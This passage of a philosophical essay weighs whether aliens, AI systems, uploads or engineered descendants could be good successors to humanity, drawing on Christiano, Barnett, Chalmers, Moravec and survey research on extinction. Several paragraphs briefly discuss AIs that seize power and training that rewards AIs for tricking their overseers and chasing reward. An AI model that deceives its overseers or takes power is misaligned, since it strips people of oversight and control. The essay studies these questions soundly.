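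Christiano can call the aliens both unaligned and good without contradicting himself because he uses "aligned" narrowly. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he described alignment as the problem of getting an AI to aim at what people want from it. Suppose an AI buys you apples because it believes you like them, but you prefer oranges. Christiano would call it aligned, because it is trying to do what you want. The aliens aren't trying to do what we want, so they would be unaligned even if they loved everything we love.

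The objector replied that we should then care about what an AI does, and about its intentions only as a guide to that. This seems right. Value continuity doesn't depend on obedience, and the aliens might share our values by coincidence. Christiano's definition doesn't settle whether people would accept them for any other reason.

Suppose an alien future is worth 100 if the aliens share our values and 0 if they don't, and the gamble is worth 90. Someone should then accept the aliens over the gamble only if she is more than 90% sure that they share our values. If she also gives 60 to a flourishing civilisation with quite different values, the threshold falls to 75%. A person who accepts the aliens may be optimistic about how similar their values are to ours, or may care less about similarity, and we can't tell which from her choice alone.

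Christiano's test for niceness also makes the aliens more like us. To pass, they must treat strangers as he thinks we should treat them, which is already one shared value. The aliens in the story have also built a civilisation, so they presumably cooperate and keep at least some promises. They are therefore a poor example of minds whose values could be anything.

The aliens would presumably be conscious, but Christiano's argument about AI suggests that this would not be enough to make their future good. He separates whether an AI deserves kind treatment from whether it wants good things, and thinks the second question matters far more in the long run. Even if an AI wanted some kind of object to exist and those objects turned out to have valuable experiences, he would expect little good from this, because nobody would be trying to make the experiences better.

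One person suggested in reply that a good successor is one whose wants we could imagine having if only inessential facts about us were different. Rosa can imagine liking alien music if her ears worked differently, but she can't imagine wanting everyone to be miserable. He admitted that he didn't know which facts are essential. Hanson had the same difficulty when he tried to say how general a value must be before its loss matters.

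Evolution gives some reason to expect an alien civilisation's values to resemble ours. In the discussion of Christiano's argument, one person claimed that evolution had hardwired our basic values and that we share many of them even with dinosaurs. *Maiasaura*, a dinosaur that lived about 76 million years ago, had relationships we would recognise. But dinosaurs and humans share a distant ancestor, which may explain the similarity. Octopuses are a better test because their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm. Barnett takes them as evidence that consciousness has evolved more than once. But they are mostly solitary, so evolution can apparently produce an intelligent animal with little use for friendship.

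### Aliens, AI systems and engineered descendants

On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Barnett and a critic argued about whether evolved aliens would be better successors than AI. The critic thought that a universe run by aliens would have 50–90% of the value of one run by humans, and that one taken over by AIs would have only 10–30%. Barnett called this ranking bizarre because AIs learn from human data and people will try to give them good values, while neither is true of aliens. He compared it to preferring aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants.

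Three features explain most of the disagreement:

| Successor | Mind shaped by evolution | Learned from people | Descended from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved aliens | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems | No | Yes | No |
| Engineered human descendants | Yes, then altered | Yes | Yes |

Barnett gives most weight to learning from people, which puts AIs and engineered descendants ahead of aliens as successors. He concedes that an AI could pick up human concepts without human preferences, so training on human writing doesn't guarantee value continuity. He suspects that his critic is biased towards evolved or biological beings. Christiano's aliens would separate a bias towards evolved beings from a bias towards biological ones, because they evolved but exist only in a computer.

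The critic's reason was closer to the golden rule. He thought aliens were in roughly our position, so swapping places with them seemed fair, and he said the same of dogs. He also put less weight on his values that depended most on the accidents of evolved life, so he wouldn't mind much if aliens lacked them. Neither consideration requires the aliens to have learned anything from humans. He thought both applied less well to AI.

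Barnett and his critic disagreed mainly about the aliens and hardly at all about unaligned AI. Barnett put the value of unaligned AIs built tomorrow at 15% of that of aligned AIs built tomorrow, though he hadn't thought much about the exact figure. That is within his critic's range, although they used slightly different baselines. Even by the critic's estimates, the aliens would probably fail Christiano's test, since his highest estimate only just reaches the 90% it requires.

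The critic was also comparing ordinary aliens with AIs that had seized power, and he took the seizure as strong evidence that the AIs' makers had failed to give them the intended values. Suppose that 80% of possible AIs would create a future worth 80 and the rest would create one worth 10. An AI picked at random would then create a future worth 66 on average. But if the good AIs seize power 5% of the time and the bad ones 50% of the time, the average for AIs that have seized power is 30. Aliens who would create a future worth 50 would rank below the random AI but above the one that had seized power. A fair comparison would use either aliens who had also seized power or AIs that had received it peacefully.

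The critic worried about training as well as takeovers. He imagined AIs that spend the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality text and are then selected for their skill at tricking their overseers and pursuing reward. Barnett replied that evolution and culture also reward deception. People often mislead one another about their motives, and someone who became a dictator might not do what he had said he would. He didn't see why aliens would be more honest. He also doubted that a takeover was strong evidence of bad values, partly because the word "takeover" is so vague that it might cover rule by politicians.

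Aliens might not stay in charge for long either. Barnett pointed out that they could build their own AIs and re-engineer themselves, in which case preferring aliens to our AIs may amount to preferring the aliens' AIs to ours. His critic would need a reason to think the aliens would choose their successors better than we would. There may be one for Christiano's simulated aliens, since they think fast enough to keep up with what they build, but aliens on an ordinary planet don't have that advantage.

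Engineered human descendants have all three features in the table, and neither man objected to them in principle. The critic was happy with slow genetic engineering, but he cared as much about how people chose their successors as about ancestry. Ideally, he thought, people would think for as long as it helped, then hand over to slightly wiser beings, who would do the same. Christiano also preferred to keep the choice open. He would rather build an aligned AI than an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor, because people could still hand over the universe later but might never be able to take it back.

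## Uploads and gradual replacement

Christiano's aliens run on a computer and have no human past. An upload of Rosa would also run on a computer, but everything in it would come from her. If the procedure worked, the upload would remember Rosa's childhood, love opera and worry about Lena.

Biological continuity covers both substrate, the material a mind runs on, and lineage. A world of uploads loses the first, because its minds no longer run on living tissue, but its lineage to humans is about as close as it could be. Suppose someone rates a future of humans at 100, a future of uploads with the same values at 90, and a future of newly built AIs with those values at 60. The 40-point difference between humans and new AIs is the weight she gives biology, of which 30 points are for lineage and 10 are for living tissue. Someone whose ratings were 100, 60 and 60 would also give biology a weight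 of 40, but all of it would be for living tissue.

Uploads also avoid the difficulty with self-referring values. Unlike a newly built AI, an upload of Rosa can fully share her wish for Lena's family to continue even in a world without humans, provided Lena's upload counts as Lena.

### Whether humanity would be extinct

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask whether humanity should count as extinct if no biological humans remain but emulations of them still run. They leave the question open because they suspect that most current approaches to preventing extinction don't depend much on the answer, though they allow that it could become important.

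Whether uploads are human could matter even to their own definitions. They call a sufficiently powerful AI misaligned if it brings about conditions in which the human species can't survive. They also note that humans need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. Suppose an AI uploads everybody faithfully and then lets the air turn poisonous. Humanity has survived if uploads are human, but otherwise this AI is, by their definition, as misaligned as one that poisoned everybody without uploading them first.

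In Torres's terms, the upload world is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the species is gone but has left successors. This classification doesn't establish whether anything worth keeping has been lost, which depends on details that the question leaves out.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a destructive method in which technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. If the upload is the same person, that person survives. If it isn't, the procedure kills the person and creates a replica, and uploading everyone would kill everyone, though with their consent. People who dislike the upload world may be objecting to those deaths.

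A nondestructive scan avoids the question of whether uploading kills people. Suppose everyone is scanned, chooses to have no children and dies naturally at ninety in their original body, while the uploads carry on. Nobody dies early, whichever theory of personal identity is correct, so someone who still thinks humans should have continued can't be objecting to a killing.

Nondestructive uploading has its own drawback as a test, because the original is there for comparison. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose biological self, BioDave, survives alongside his upload, DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is some kind of copy. On "closest-continuer" theories of identity, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, so DigiDave would be Dave if BioDave had not survived. Some people find it unacceptable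 for DigiDave's identity to depend on what happened to somebody else. The presence of originals could also distort verdicts about whole populations. Readers may think of uploads as copies while the originals are alive and as heirs once the originals are dead, even though the uploads have not changed.

It also matters whether one person uploads or everybody does. If only Rosa uploads and the procedure fails, her family loses her. If everybody uploads and there is a 10% chance that uploads feel nothing, there is a 10% chance that human consciousness will end for good and nobody will be left who could find out.

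Uploading can also preserve each person's values without preserving humanity's, because some uploads may be copied far more than others. Critch and Krueger mention Hanson's picture of an economy in which emulations, modified and selected for valuable work, do most of the jobs. Suppose a society has ten thousand faithful uploads, and employers make a million copies of one who never wants a day off and cares little about friendship or music. About 99% of the population now shares that person's values, even though every upload still cares about what its original cared about.

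Preserving a person's values may not preserve consciousness. In one of the mind transfers that Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* offers squeamish readers, a person wears a small computer for most of his life, perhaps like a pair of glasses. The computer watches and listens until it can predict everything he does and fool his friends on the telephone. When he dies, it moves into a mechanical body and takes over his responsibilities. It might continue to act on his values for centuries, but it learned them by observing him and needn't work anything like his brain. Even people who are confident that a neuron-for-neuron copy would be conscious may doubt that this machine is.

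### One neuron at a time

Moravec's better-known method works from inside the brain. *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, describes a patient who lies awake while a robot surgeon opens his skull. The surgeon scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that models it. The patient gets a button that temporarily replaces the tissue with the program. He switches back and forth and should notice no difference. Once he is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the body dies, and the patient opens his eyes in a new one. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the surgeon works on clumps of about a hundred neurons.

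If the program does exactly what the tissue did, the rest of the patient's brain receives the same signals, so he will report no difference when he presses the button, whether or not his experience has changed. Moravec therefore needs a reason to think that an unchanged report means unchanged experience.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, supplies one. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He considers systems with the same functional organisation as a brain, meaning that their parts have corresponding states, which affect one another and the system's behaviour in the same pattern. Such a system is a functional isomorph of the brain. His fading-qualia argument runs as follows:

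1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of someone's brain, called Robot, has no experience at all.
2. Replace that person's neurons with chips one at a time. Each chip responds to every input as the neuron did, so every being in the series between the person and Robot behaves identically.
3. Experience must then disappear somewhere along the series, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, can wipe out a rich field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
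5. If it fades gradually, there is someone in the middle, called Joe, who watches a basketball game and praises the bright red uniforms while seeing only a tepid pink. Joe is rational and attentive, and he is wrong about nearly everything he feels.
6. Both possibilities are hard to believe, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

The philosopher John Searle had described the middle of the series differently. In his version, the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient has nothing to form this horrified thought with, because his remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips do only what the missing neurons would have done. Some real patients deny that they are blind, but unlike Joe's, their reasoning is impaired.

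A second argument concerns which experiences an isomorph has. In this thought experiment, surgeons install a silicon circuit beside the neurons that make a man see red. The circuit would make him see blue instead, and a switch selects between the two. When he flips the switch back and forth, the apple he is looking at alternates between red and blue in his experience, yet he notices nothing because his functional organisation never changes. Chalmers finds this even less believable than Joe's case, and concludes that isomorphs have the same kinds of experience as the original.

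Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility and accepts that he can't prove it. Someone can still believe that Joe is possible, but must then accept that a rational person could be badly wrong about his own experience. Some critics doubt that the replacement story should persuade anyone who isn't already persuaded, since the chips would make the patient give the same cheerful reports whether or not his experience had faded. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, looks for a reply that doesn't require experience to fade. He also notes that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed no conscious system made of anything but neurons and similar cells, because the principle covers what an isomorph would experience, not whether anyone could build one out of silicon.

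If the argument works, a faithful upload is conscious, so people who reject the upload world can't object that nobody there feels anything. The argument helps much less with newly built AI, which isn't an isomorph of anybody's brain. It undermines the claim that silicon can't support experience, but it doesn't show that silicon organized differently from a brain does.

Chalmers's argument also stops applying once the patient leaves the clinic and starts to improve himself. In *After Life*, he turns his speed up a thousandfold, gets bored, and edits his program so that boredom sets in later. Then he needs more memory, makes copies of himself, merges their memories, and trades skills and attitudes with other people until most of what he remembers happened to somebody else. No functional isomorph of the original brain remains, so the argument no longer guarantees that the experiences are the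 same.

### Whether the patient survives

A copy of you could be conscious, and even have the same experiences as you, without being you. Chalmers illustrates this with a twin who duplicates you molecule for molecule. If someone kills you and spares the twin, you have still died, though the twin's survival may be some consolation.

Chalmers then argues that gradual uploading differs from destructive uploading. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any single month's replacement turns Dave into somebody else, and if he remains the same person through each month, he is the same person at the end. Anyone who disagrees must either name a month in which he dies or say that survival comes in degrees and that he dies slowly. Chalmers finds it unclear why we should say the latter, since the matter in everybody's brain also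 changes over the years. He would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading but would happily upload gradually.

The monthly argument resembles the faulty argument that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Chalmers denies that his fading-qualia argument has the same flaw. It allows for intermediate cases but gives a separate reason to think they don't occur, namely that Joe would be absurdly wrong about himself. No similar reason rules out partial survival or partial membership in a species.

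If Dave survives a hundred months of replacement, he presumably survives a hundred hours, and it isn't obvious why he shouldn't survive a hundred seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that the two methods are equivalent for personal identity. That conclusion could reassure people about the fast method or alarm them about the slow one, and some philosophers are pessimistic about both for the same reasons. Chalmers thinks pessimists about instant uploading do best to argue that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement help carry a person's identity from one system to the next.

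Moravec avoids the problem by identifying a person with the pattern and process in his head and body. If the process continues, so does he, and "the rest is mere jelly". On this view, two copies are one person at the moment of copying, but after living apart for a year they are two people, and killing either is murder. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, is more cautious. A token is a particular thing, such as one printed copy of a novel, and a type is a kind of thing, such as the novel itself. Walker holds that uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that someone may have good reason to think the exchange worthwhile.

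Saving the type is enough for value continuity. Rosa's upload will defend fairness as firmly as Rosa did, whichever theory of identity is right. But the dispute matters to Rosa's wish for her granddaughter Lena to live, because if Lena died, a perfect replica would give Rosa something different.

Whether Dave's species continues is a separate question. Moravec's patient loses his body, but Chalmers's chips could sit in an ordinary skull. After a hundred months, Dave might still have a human body and father children in the usual way, and those children would have ordinary brains. If everybody had the operation at fifty, every older mind would run on silicon, but biological continuity would survive for as long as people chose to have children.

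Personal survival doesn't guarantee value continuity either. Chalmers thinks someone could reasonably claim to have survived even a complete overhaul of his cognitive architecture, if it happened one component at a time with enough psychological continuity at each stage. Moravec's patient might meet that condition for a long time. After enough editing and merging, the result might be a person who has a good claim to be Dave but cares about nothing that Dave cared about.

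### Chimps, llamas and a fast simulation

Panickssery's chimps and llamas raise a similar question about whole populations. In the gradual change that she accepts, each generation must produce the next as well as endorse it, and nobody is replaced at any particular instant. Her model is the evolution of chimps into humans, as opposed to the llamas' takeover. (Humans and chimps really descend from a common ancestor, which would serve her purpose as well.)

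Suppose that the llamas in the story don't sterilise the chimps or otherwise interfere with their breeding, but run such pleasant orchards that the chimps lose interest in having young. If Panickssery still objects, she is no longer objecting to force. She may want successors to descend from those they succeed, or she may mind that one group displaces another within living memory.

Some people told her that if she accepts chimps becoming humans, she should accept a fast, accurate simulation of the same process. Her family would enter a computer as uploads and have descendants there, who would later come out and repopulate the world. She answered that this might be fine if the simulation had no bugs and the uploads lived lives as real as ours. She added that every intermediate generation would have to live in full, because she values her children for their own sake and not for the grandchildren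 they produce.

This answer helps show what she means by gradual. At a million times normal speed, six million years of evolution would take six years. Her neighbours would see a family go into a computer and a new species come out within that time, but for the people inside, every childhood would last as long as it does now. She seems to care much more about how many complete lives there are between the beginning and the end than about how long they take by an outside clock.

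But the neighbours have reason to feel like the chimps in the llama story, because strangers who don't descend from them have arrived to repopulate the planet, and the neighbours didn't agree to it. The same event can be gradual descent for one family and sudden displacement for another. Satisfying everybody's attachment to lineage would mean putting every family into the simulation, or at least everyone who wanted descendants in the new species.

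Someone else asked about a family that never leaves the computer because life there is better. Its members would have lost their bodies, but nobody would have replaced them. If all of humanity voluntarily did the same, it would leave the physical world to machines acting as caretakers. Panickssery's objection to replacement hardly seems to apply to this case, which is close to the one Critch and Krueger leave open.

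Panickssery also considers editing herself, gene by gene, into her own very remote descendant. She is uncertain but thinks she might support this if she could reflect seriously on each step and endorse it. Unlike ordinary descent, this process involves no births or intervening generations. At one edit a day, ten thousand edits would take about twenty-seven years. The resulting being would have the genes of someone from the far future and the memories of a woman born in the twentieth or twenty-first century.

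Those memories make this endpoint different from the one evolution would reach. The distant descendant would remember a childhood among people of its own kind and would know Panickssery as a name in a family tree, if at all. If Panickssery prefers the edited version, she may just prefer to be alive. To test whether she cares about the steps, we would have to compare the edited version with one whom surgeons changed overnight, and who has the same final genes and memories of her earlier life.

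### Descent, endorsement and unnoticed change

Gradual replacement can have three features: descent from the earlier population, endorsement of each step, and change too slow for anyone to notice. The usual stories combine these features, which makes them easy to confuse, so it helps to imagine three futures that each have only one. In all three, nobody dies early, and the Earth ends up with the same sort of people, who are conscious and fairly happy but share only a small part of our values.

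- *The pollutant.* A chemical gets into the world's water and alters every embryo conceived after a certain year. The children love their parents but grow up caring about very little that their parents care about. Nobody agreed to this, and everybody can see what has happened within a decade.
- *The guests.* Friendly aliens visit the Earth. People study them for thirty years, argue about them, and decide unanimously to have no more children and to leave the planet to the guests. The decision takes effect on an agreed date.
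- *The settlers.* Aliens who look exactly like humans move in a few at a time over ten thousand years. They never have children with humans. Human births decline slightly in each generation, nobody investigates why, and nobody realises that the last human has died.

| Case | Descent | Endorsement | Change too slow to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pollutant | Yes | No | No |
| The guests | No | Yes | No |
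| The settlers | No | No | Yes |
| Chimps become humans | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llamas sterilise the chimps | No | No | No |

Panickssery's comparison changes both descent and the visibility of the change, so preferring the first story to the second doesn't show which of these two differences she cares about. Her favoured example, the evolution of humans from apes, also lacks the endorsement she asks for, since no ape considered the prospect of humans and approved it. If the evolution of humans was acceptable anyway, endorsement can't be necessary in every case. She could reply that apes couldn't endorse anything, whereas people can, and that ignoring someone's judgment is worse than proceeding when there is no judgment to ignore.

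The settlers' case seems the least attractive of the three, at least to anyone who would have objected. Slow change may spare people distress, but here it does so by keeping them from learning something they would want to know. Visible change would have given them a chance to object. This suggests that whatever is good about gradual replacement comes from descent, endorsement, or something that slow change makes possible, such as time to think.

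Descent gives the pollutant's victims some consolation, because they have children whom they love and who love them. But Rosa would presumably be horrified if Lena were one of the altered children, and descent wouldn't restore the values Lena had lost. The guests are harder to object to because people have knowingly chosen them. Anyone who still regrets the choice has to say that humanity made a mistake, or that the wishes of everybody alive weren't the only ones that counted.

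### Losing five per cent at a time

Endorsement of each step protects the original values less than it seems to. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of the previous generation's values and replaces the rest with new ones, and lost values never return. After *n* generations, the share of the original values that remains is 0.95ⁿ. At 25 years per generation, about 60% remain after 250 years (10 generations), half after about 340 years, and 8% after 1,250 years (50 generations).

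Now suppose that people will endorse any successors who share at least 90% of their values. Every generation endorses its children, who share 95%, and its grandchildren, who share just over 90%, but would reject its great-grandchildren, who share less than 86%. Each of the fifty generations can therefore endorse the next one, even though the first would have rejected almost all the later ones.

The figures are made up, and the result depends heavily on how values are lost. If half our values never changed and the other half shrank by 10% each generation, the first generation would still lose 5%. But 67% would remain after ten generations, and just over half would remain after fifty. Someone who had watched only one generation couldn't tell these two futures apart. The dispute over whether human biology protects a core of human values therefore matters much more over fifty generations than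 over one.

Slow losses also have to be very small to be harmless. To keep 90% of our values over fifty generations, each generation could lose only about 0.2% of what it inherited. A change that small would be hard to measure, and persuading anyone to worry about it would be even harder.

Chalmers's reason for thinking that consciousness doesn't fade under gradual replacement gives no reason to think that values don't. It relies on Joe being implausible, since he would have to be rational yet badly wrong about what he was experiencing at that moment. The people of the fiftieth generation know what they care about, and may only be mistaken about what people cared about 1,250 years earlier, which is an ordinary mistake.

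### Why the slow route might be acceptable

If someone offered to replace everybody's children tomorrow with people who shared only 8% of our values, almost everyone would refuse. Why should the same people be acceptable if they arrive in 1,250 years instead?

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec argues that anything that survives long enough must change in directions it didn't choose, and that death differs from this only in its "relative abruptness". He expects competition to shape minds towards the same end whether machines carry on our heritage alone or together with copies of us, so he thinks it makes no ultimate difference which we choose. But even if the two outcomes eventually converge, we may have good reason to prefer one because of what happens before then. His argument also gives little evidence for his forecast that competition will make them converge.

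One reply is to count the lives along the way, scoring each generation by the share of our values it keeps. If values decline by 5% a generation, the first fifty generations score about 17.5 in total. If values drop to their final level at once and stay there, the same fifty generations score about 3.8. The slow decline is much better, even though both futures end at the same level. It also disappoints fewer people, because most of us have definite wishes for our children and grandchildren but only vague ones for people a thousand years away. Scoring every generation fits Panickssery's insistence that each one matters for its own sake.

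This explains why a slow loss is better than a fast one, but it doesn't make the endpoint good. If humanity lasts for another thousand generations at the final level, each future gains another 77 points, so the slow route's lead of about 14 points looks modest. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future will think the slow route only delays the loss.

The best reply is that a slow route can give people reasons to change their minds. A student may reject the last line of a proof when she first sees it and accept it after working through the steps. If each generation learns something and revises its values accordingly, the first generation may reject the endpoint because it doesn't yet know what later generations will learn. On this view, the slow route is some evidence that the endpoint was never as bad as it looked, though it wouldn't excuse an endpoint that really was bad.

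That evidence matters only if learning caused the change. One respondent to Panickssery reported that his 2010 self would have been horrified by who he had become by 2025. He had resisted the changes for months, but after reflection he now endorsed them completely and rejected many of his old core values. He expected to change again in ways that would horrify him now. His approval may show that he grew wiser, but he would also approve if his values had merely drifted, because he judges the change by the values he ended up with.

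A fairer test would be to give people today all the facts, arguments and experience that later generations will have, without directly altering what they care about, and then ask what they think of the people of the fiftieth generation. If they approve, humanity has learned something through the slow route, and the sudden offer was wrong mainly because it left out that learning. If they are still horrified, the slow route has only made the loss easier to bear. Nobody can run this test properly, and it isn't always clear where gaining experience ends and changing someone's values begins.

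Slow change also has the practical advantage of leaving time to stop. Critch and Krueger describe an extinction that humanity is able to prevent at every point but never does. Gradual value loss could go the same way. In the example, the fortieth generation shares only 13% of our values. It could reverse the change but would have little reason to, because going back would mean giving up most of what it cares about. If anyone objects, it will probably have to be one of the first few generations, while the losses are still small enough to ignore.

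## How people answer, and how wording changes the answer

Most judgments about these thought experiments have so far come from philosophers, bloggers and the people who argue with them online. Few of these people are typical of the public, and many had a theory to defend before they considered the case. Psychologists have asked more ordinary groups related questions, but nearly always about extinction rather than succession.

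Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report that about two thirds of people think it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. The share was 69% in an American group in 2022, 70% in a Chinese group in 2023 and 66% in a second American group in 2024. Between 6% and 10% of each group said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The groups were small (143 to 251 people) and came from online panels, but their results were similar.

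Even this plain question gets different answers in different formats. The 2024 group also rated how bad extinction would be on a scale from 1 to 7, and 74% chose a number above the midpoint, so some people who had just declined to call extinction bad must have rated it fairly bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans chose "bad" when the only options were "bad" and "not bad".

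Priorities depend even more on the question's format. In the 2022 American group, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, but the question listed no other issues. When the 2024 group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Some answers are harder to change. Coleman and colleagues asked a thousand Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it deserved top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it made almost no difference to how people divided resources between preventing extinction and improving services such as schools and hospitals.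 A short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes, given to another group, made little difference to that division either. An earlier question can apparently change a number people have never had to think about without changing their priorities.

### Five versions of Parfit's comparison

Parfit predicted that most people would mind the step from peace to near-extinction more than the step from there to extinction. Schubert and colleagues tested this on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst then judged which step was the greater increase in badness. The researchers counted those who chose the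 step from 80% dead to extinction as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Each participant read one of five versions:

- *Control.* The catastrophe immediately kills 80% or 100% of the world's population.
- *Zebras.* It kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- *Sterility.* It leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- *Reminder.* This is the control version with a note asking people to remember the long-term consequences. Humanity might recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future after the larger one.
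- *Utopia.* If humanity survives, it goes on for a very long time without war, crime or depression, after a period of recovery if 80% have died.

These are the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
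| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right for the control version. If we include people with unexpected rankings, the share of the British sample who found extinction uniquely bad still rises from 19% in the control version to 67% in the utopia version, so leaving those people out does not explain the rest of the pattern.

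The figures are easy to misread because each answer compares two steps. Suppose killing a whole population does harm *H* to the victims, killing 80% of it does 0.8*H*, and having nobody left is a further loss *L*. The first step, killing 80%, is then a loss of 0.8*H*, and the second, killing the rest, is a loss of 0.2*H* + *L*. The second is greater only if *L* is more than 0.6*H*. (With Parfit's 99%, *L* would have to be more than 0.98*H*.) A participant might set *H* at 100 and *L* at 50 for humans, and *H* at 5 and *L* at 10 for zebras. She would call only the zebras' extinction uniquely bad, although her *L* for humans is five times as large.

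Schubert and colleagues interpret the zebra result similarly. They think people feel strongly for human victims and therefore focus on the deaths, which are nearly as numerous in the smaller catastrophe. They expected sterility to weaken that effect because it kills nobody. It did in Britain, but the American difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059).

Universal sterility is very close to Scheffler's infertile world, where he expects people to lose confidence in much of what they do. Yet 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans thought that going from no catastrophe to 80% sterility was at least as great a step as going from 80% to universal sterility. This suggests that human extinction is not the first thing most people notice. It doesn't refute Scheffler, though, because sterility seriously harms anyone who wanted children, and the first step inflicts it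 on billions of people.

The reminder comes closest to a pure framing effect, in which people judge a case differently because it is described differently, though its facts stay the same. It doubled the share in both countries. But the reminder may also have given some people new information. Someone who had assumed that civilisation could not recover from losing 80% of its people would learn that it might, and would have good reason to answer differently. Schubert, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concludes that ordinary people's views on extinction may be "relatively unstable". He suspects that small changes of wording matter more on this subject than on others, partly because most people have never thought much about it.

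Wording made much less difference to people who had thought about the question a good deal. The last column of the table comes from 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, and their answers to the two versions did not differ significantly. Reflection may have made their views stable, or they may have taken up the cause because they already held those views. In the British and American samples, people who did better on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that more reflection would lead more people to that view.

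### The missing successors

None of the five versions includes successors, so when everyone dies or becomes sterile, human beings and human values end together. In the utopia version, participants read that extinction would mean the permanent loss of "all of human knowledge and culture". The 77% may have wanted human beings to enjoy the happy future, or they may have wanted a happy future with science and music in it, whoever enjoyed them. The result therefore doesn't support either a successionist or Panickssery.

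A fairer experiment would give three groups the same peaceful beginning, in which everyone now alive has a long life and dies naturally. One group would read that later generations of humans carry on with our values. Another would read that people choose to have no children and conscious AIs with our values carry on. The third would read that people choose to have no children and nobody carries on. The gap between the first two groups' ratings would measure attachment to human beings (or to lineage), and the gap between the last two would measure how much people value the successors.

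Coleman and colleagues asked a group of Americans why extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were that it would destroy all human progress, break a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to those who died. AIs that continued human science might save some of the progress, and a peaceful end would avoid most of the pain. But most participants were imagining a catastrophe with great suffering. On average, they thought even a painless extinction would be bad, though less bad than a painful one. Nobody knows how they would have judged a painless extinction with good successors.

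Studies that ask the public directly about replacement by AI are hard to find, even among the most recent work. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023 about the possibility of sentient AI, and found considerable moral concern for its well-being. This concern doesn't imply approval of succession, because a person can want conscious machines to have good lives without wanting them to replace humanity.

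Torres and a collaborator set out to survey philosophers. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction* announced the anonymous survey of roughly fifty questions, on topics including voluntary extinction and replacement by a new species of humans. Torres does not seem to have published the results, which would have been hard to interpret because the participants were volunteers and several disputed the wording. One questioned the statement that a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good. Read literally, it means that such a world is better than nothing, but most people would take it to mean that such a world is better than one with humans in it.

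The word "extinction" caused confusion there too. Torres said in the comments that most of the questions concerned "terminal extinction", defined as the permanent disappearance of humanity without successors. Elsewhere Torres calls that "final extinction", and uses "terminal extinction" for humanity's permanent disappearance whether or not there are successors. Ordinary participants can hardly be expected to agree on what the term means if a specialist uses it in two ways.

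One voter noticed this ambiguity in *Discussion Thread*, a page from a debate week on the EA Forum. The voter wrote that many disasters in which AI kills everyone might not count as "extinction" under the forum's rules, because intelligence from Earth would survive, but expected most people to count them anyway and voted without settling the question. According to AI Frontiers, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to all intelligent life from Earth and "hx-risk" for threats to humans in particular. The 71 people in the table might therefore have judged a future with good AI successors quite differently from the extinction they read about.

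For AI professionals there are only guesses. Andrew Critch estimates from his own impressions that one in ten would accept human extinction because AI will be morally better, and that about another 5% would accept it because AI will be fitter to survive. A proper survey would have to be convincingly anonymous, since people with such views have reason to hide them. Michael Druggan posted such views and shortly afterward announced that he no longer worked at xAI, giving his posts as the reason.

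### Who approves of uploading

Uploading is the only kind of succession in this literature that psychologists have tested in some detail. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave 952 people a story modelled on Moravec's. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each one's workings to a computer. When the machines finish, they shut down, his body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about him, for example that what he did should be illegal.

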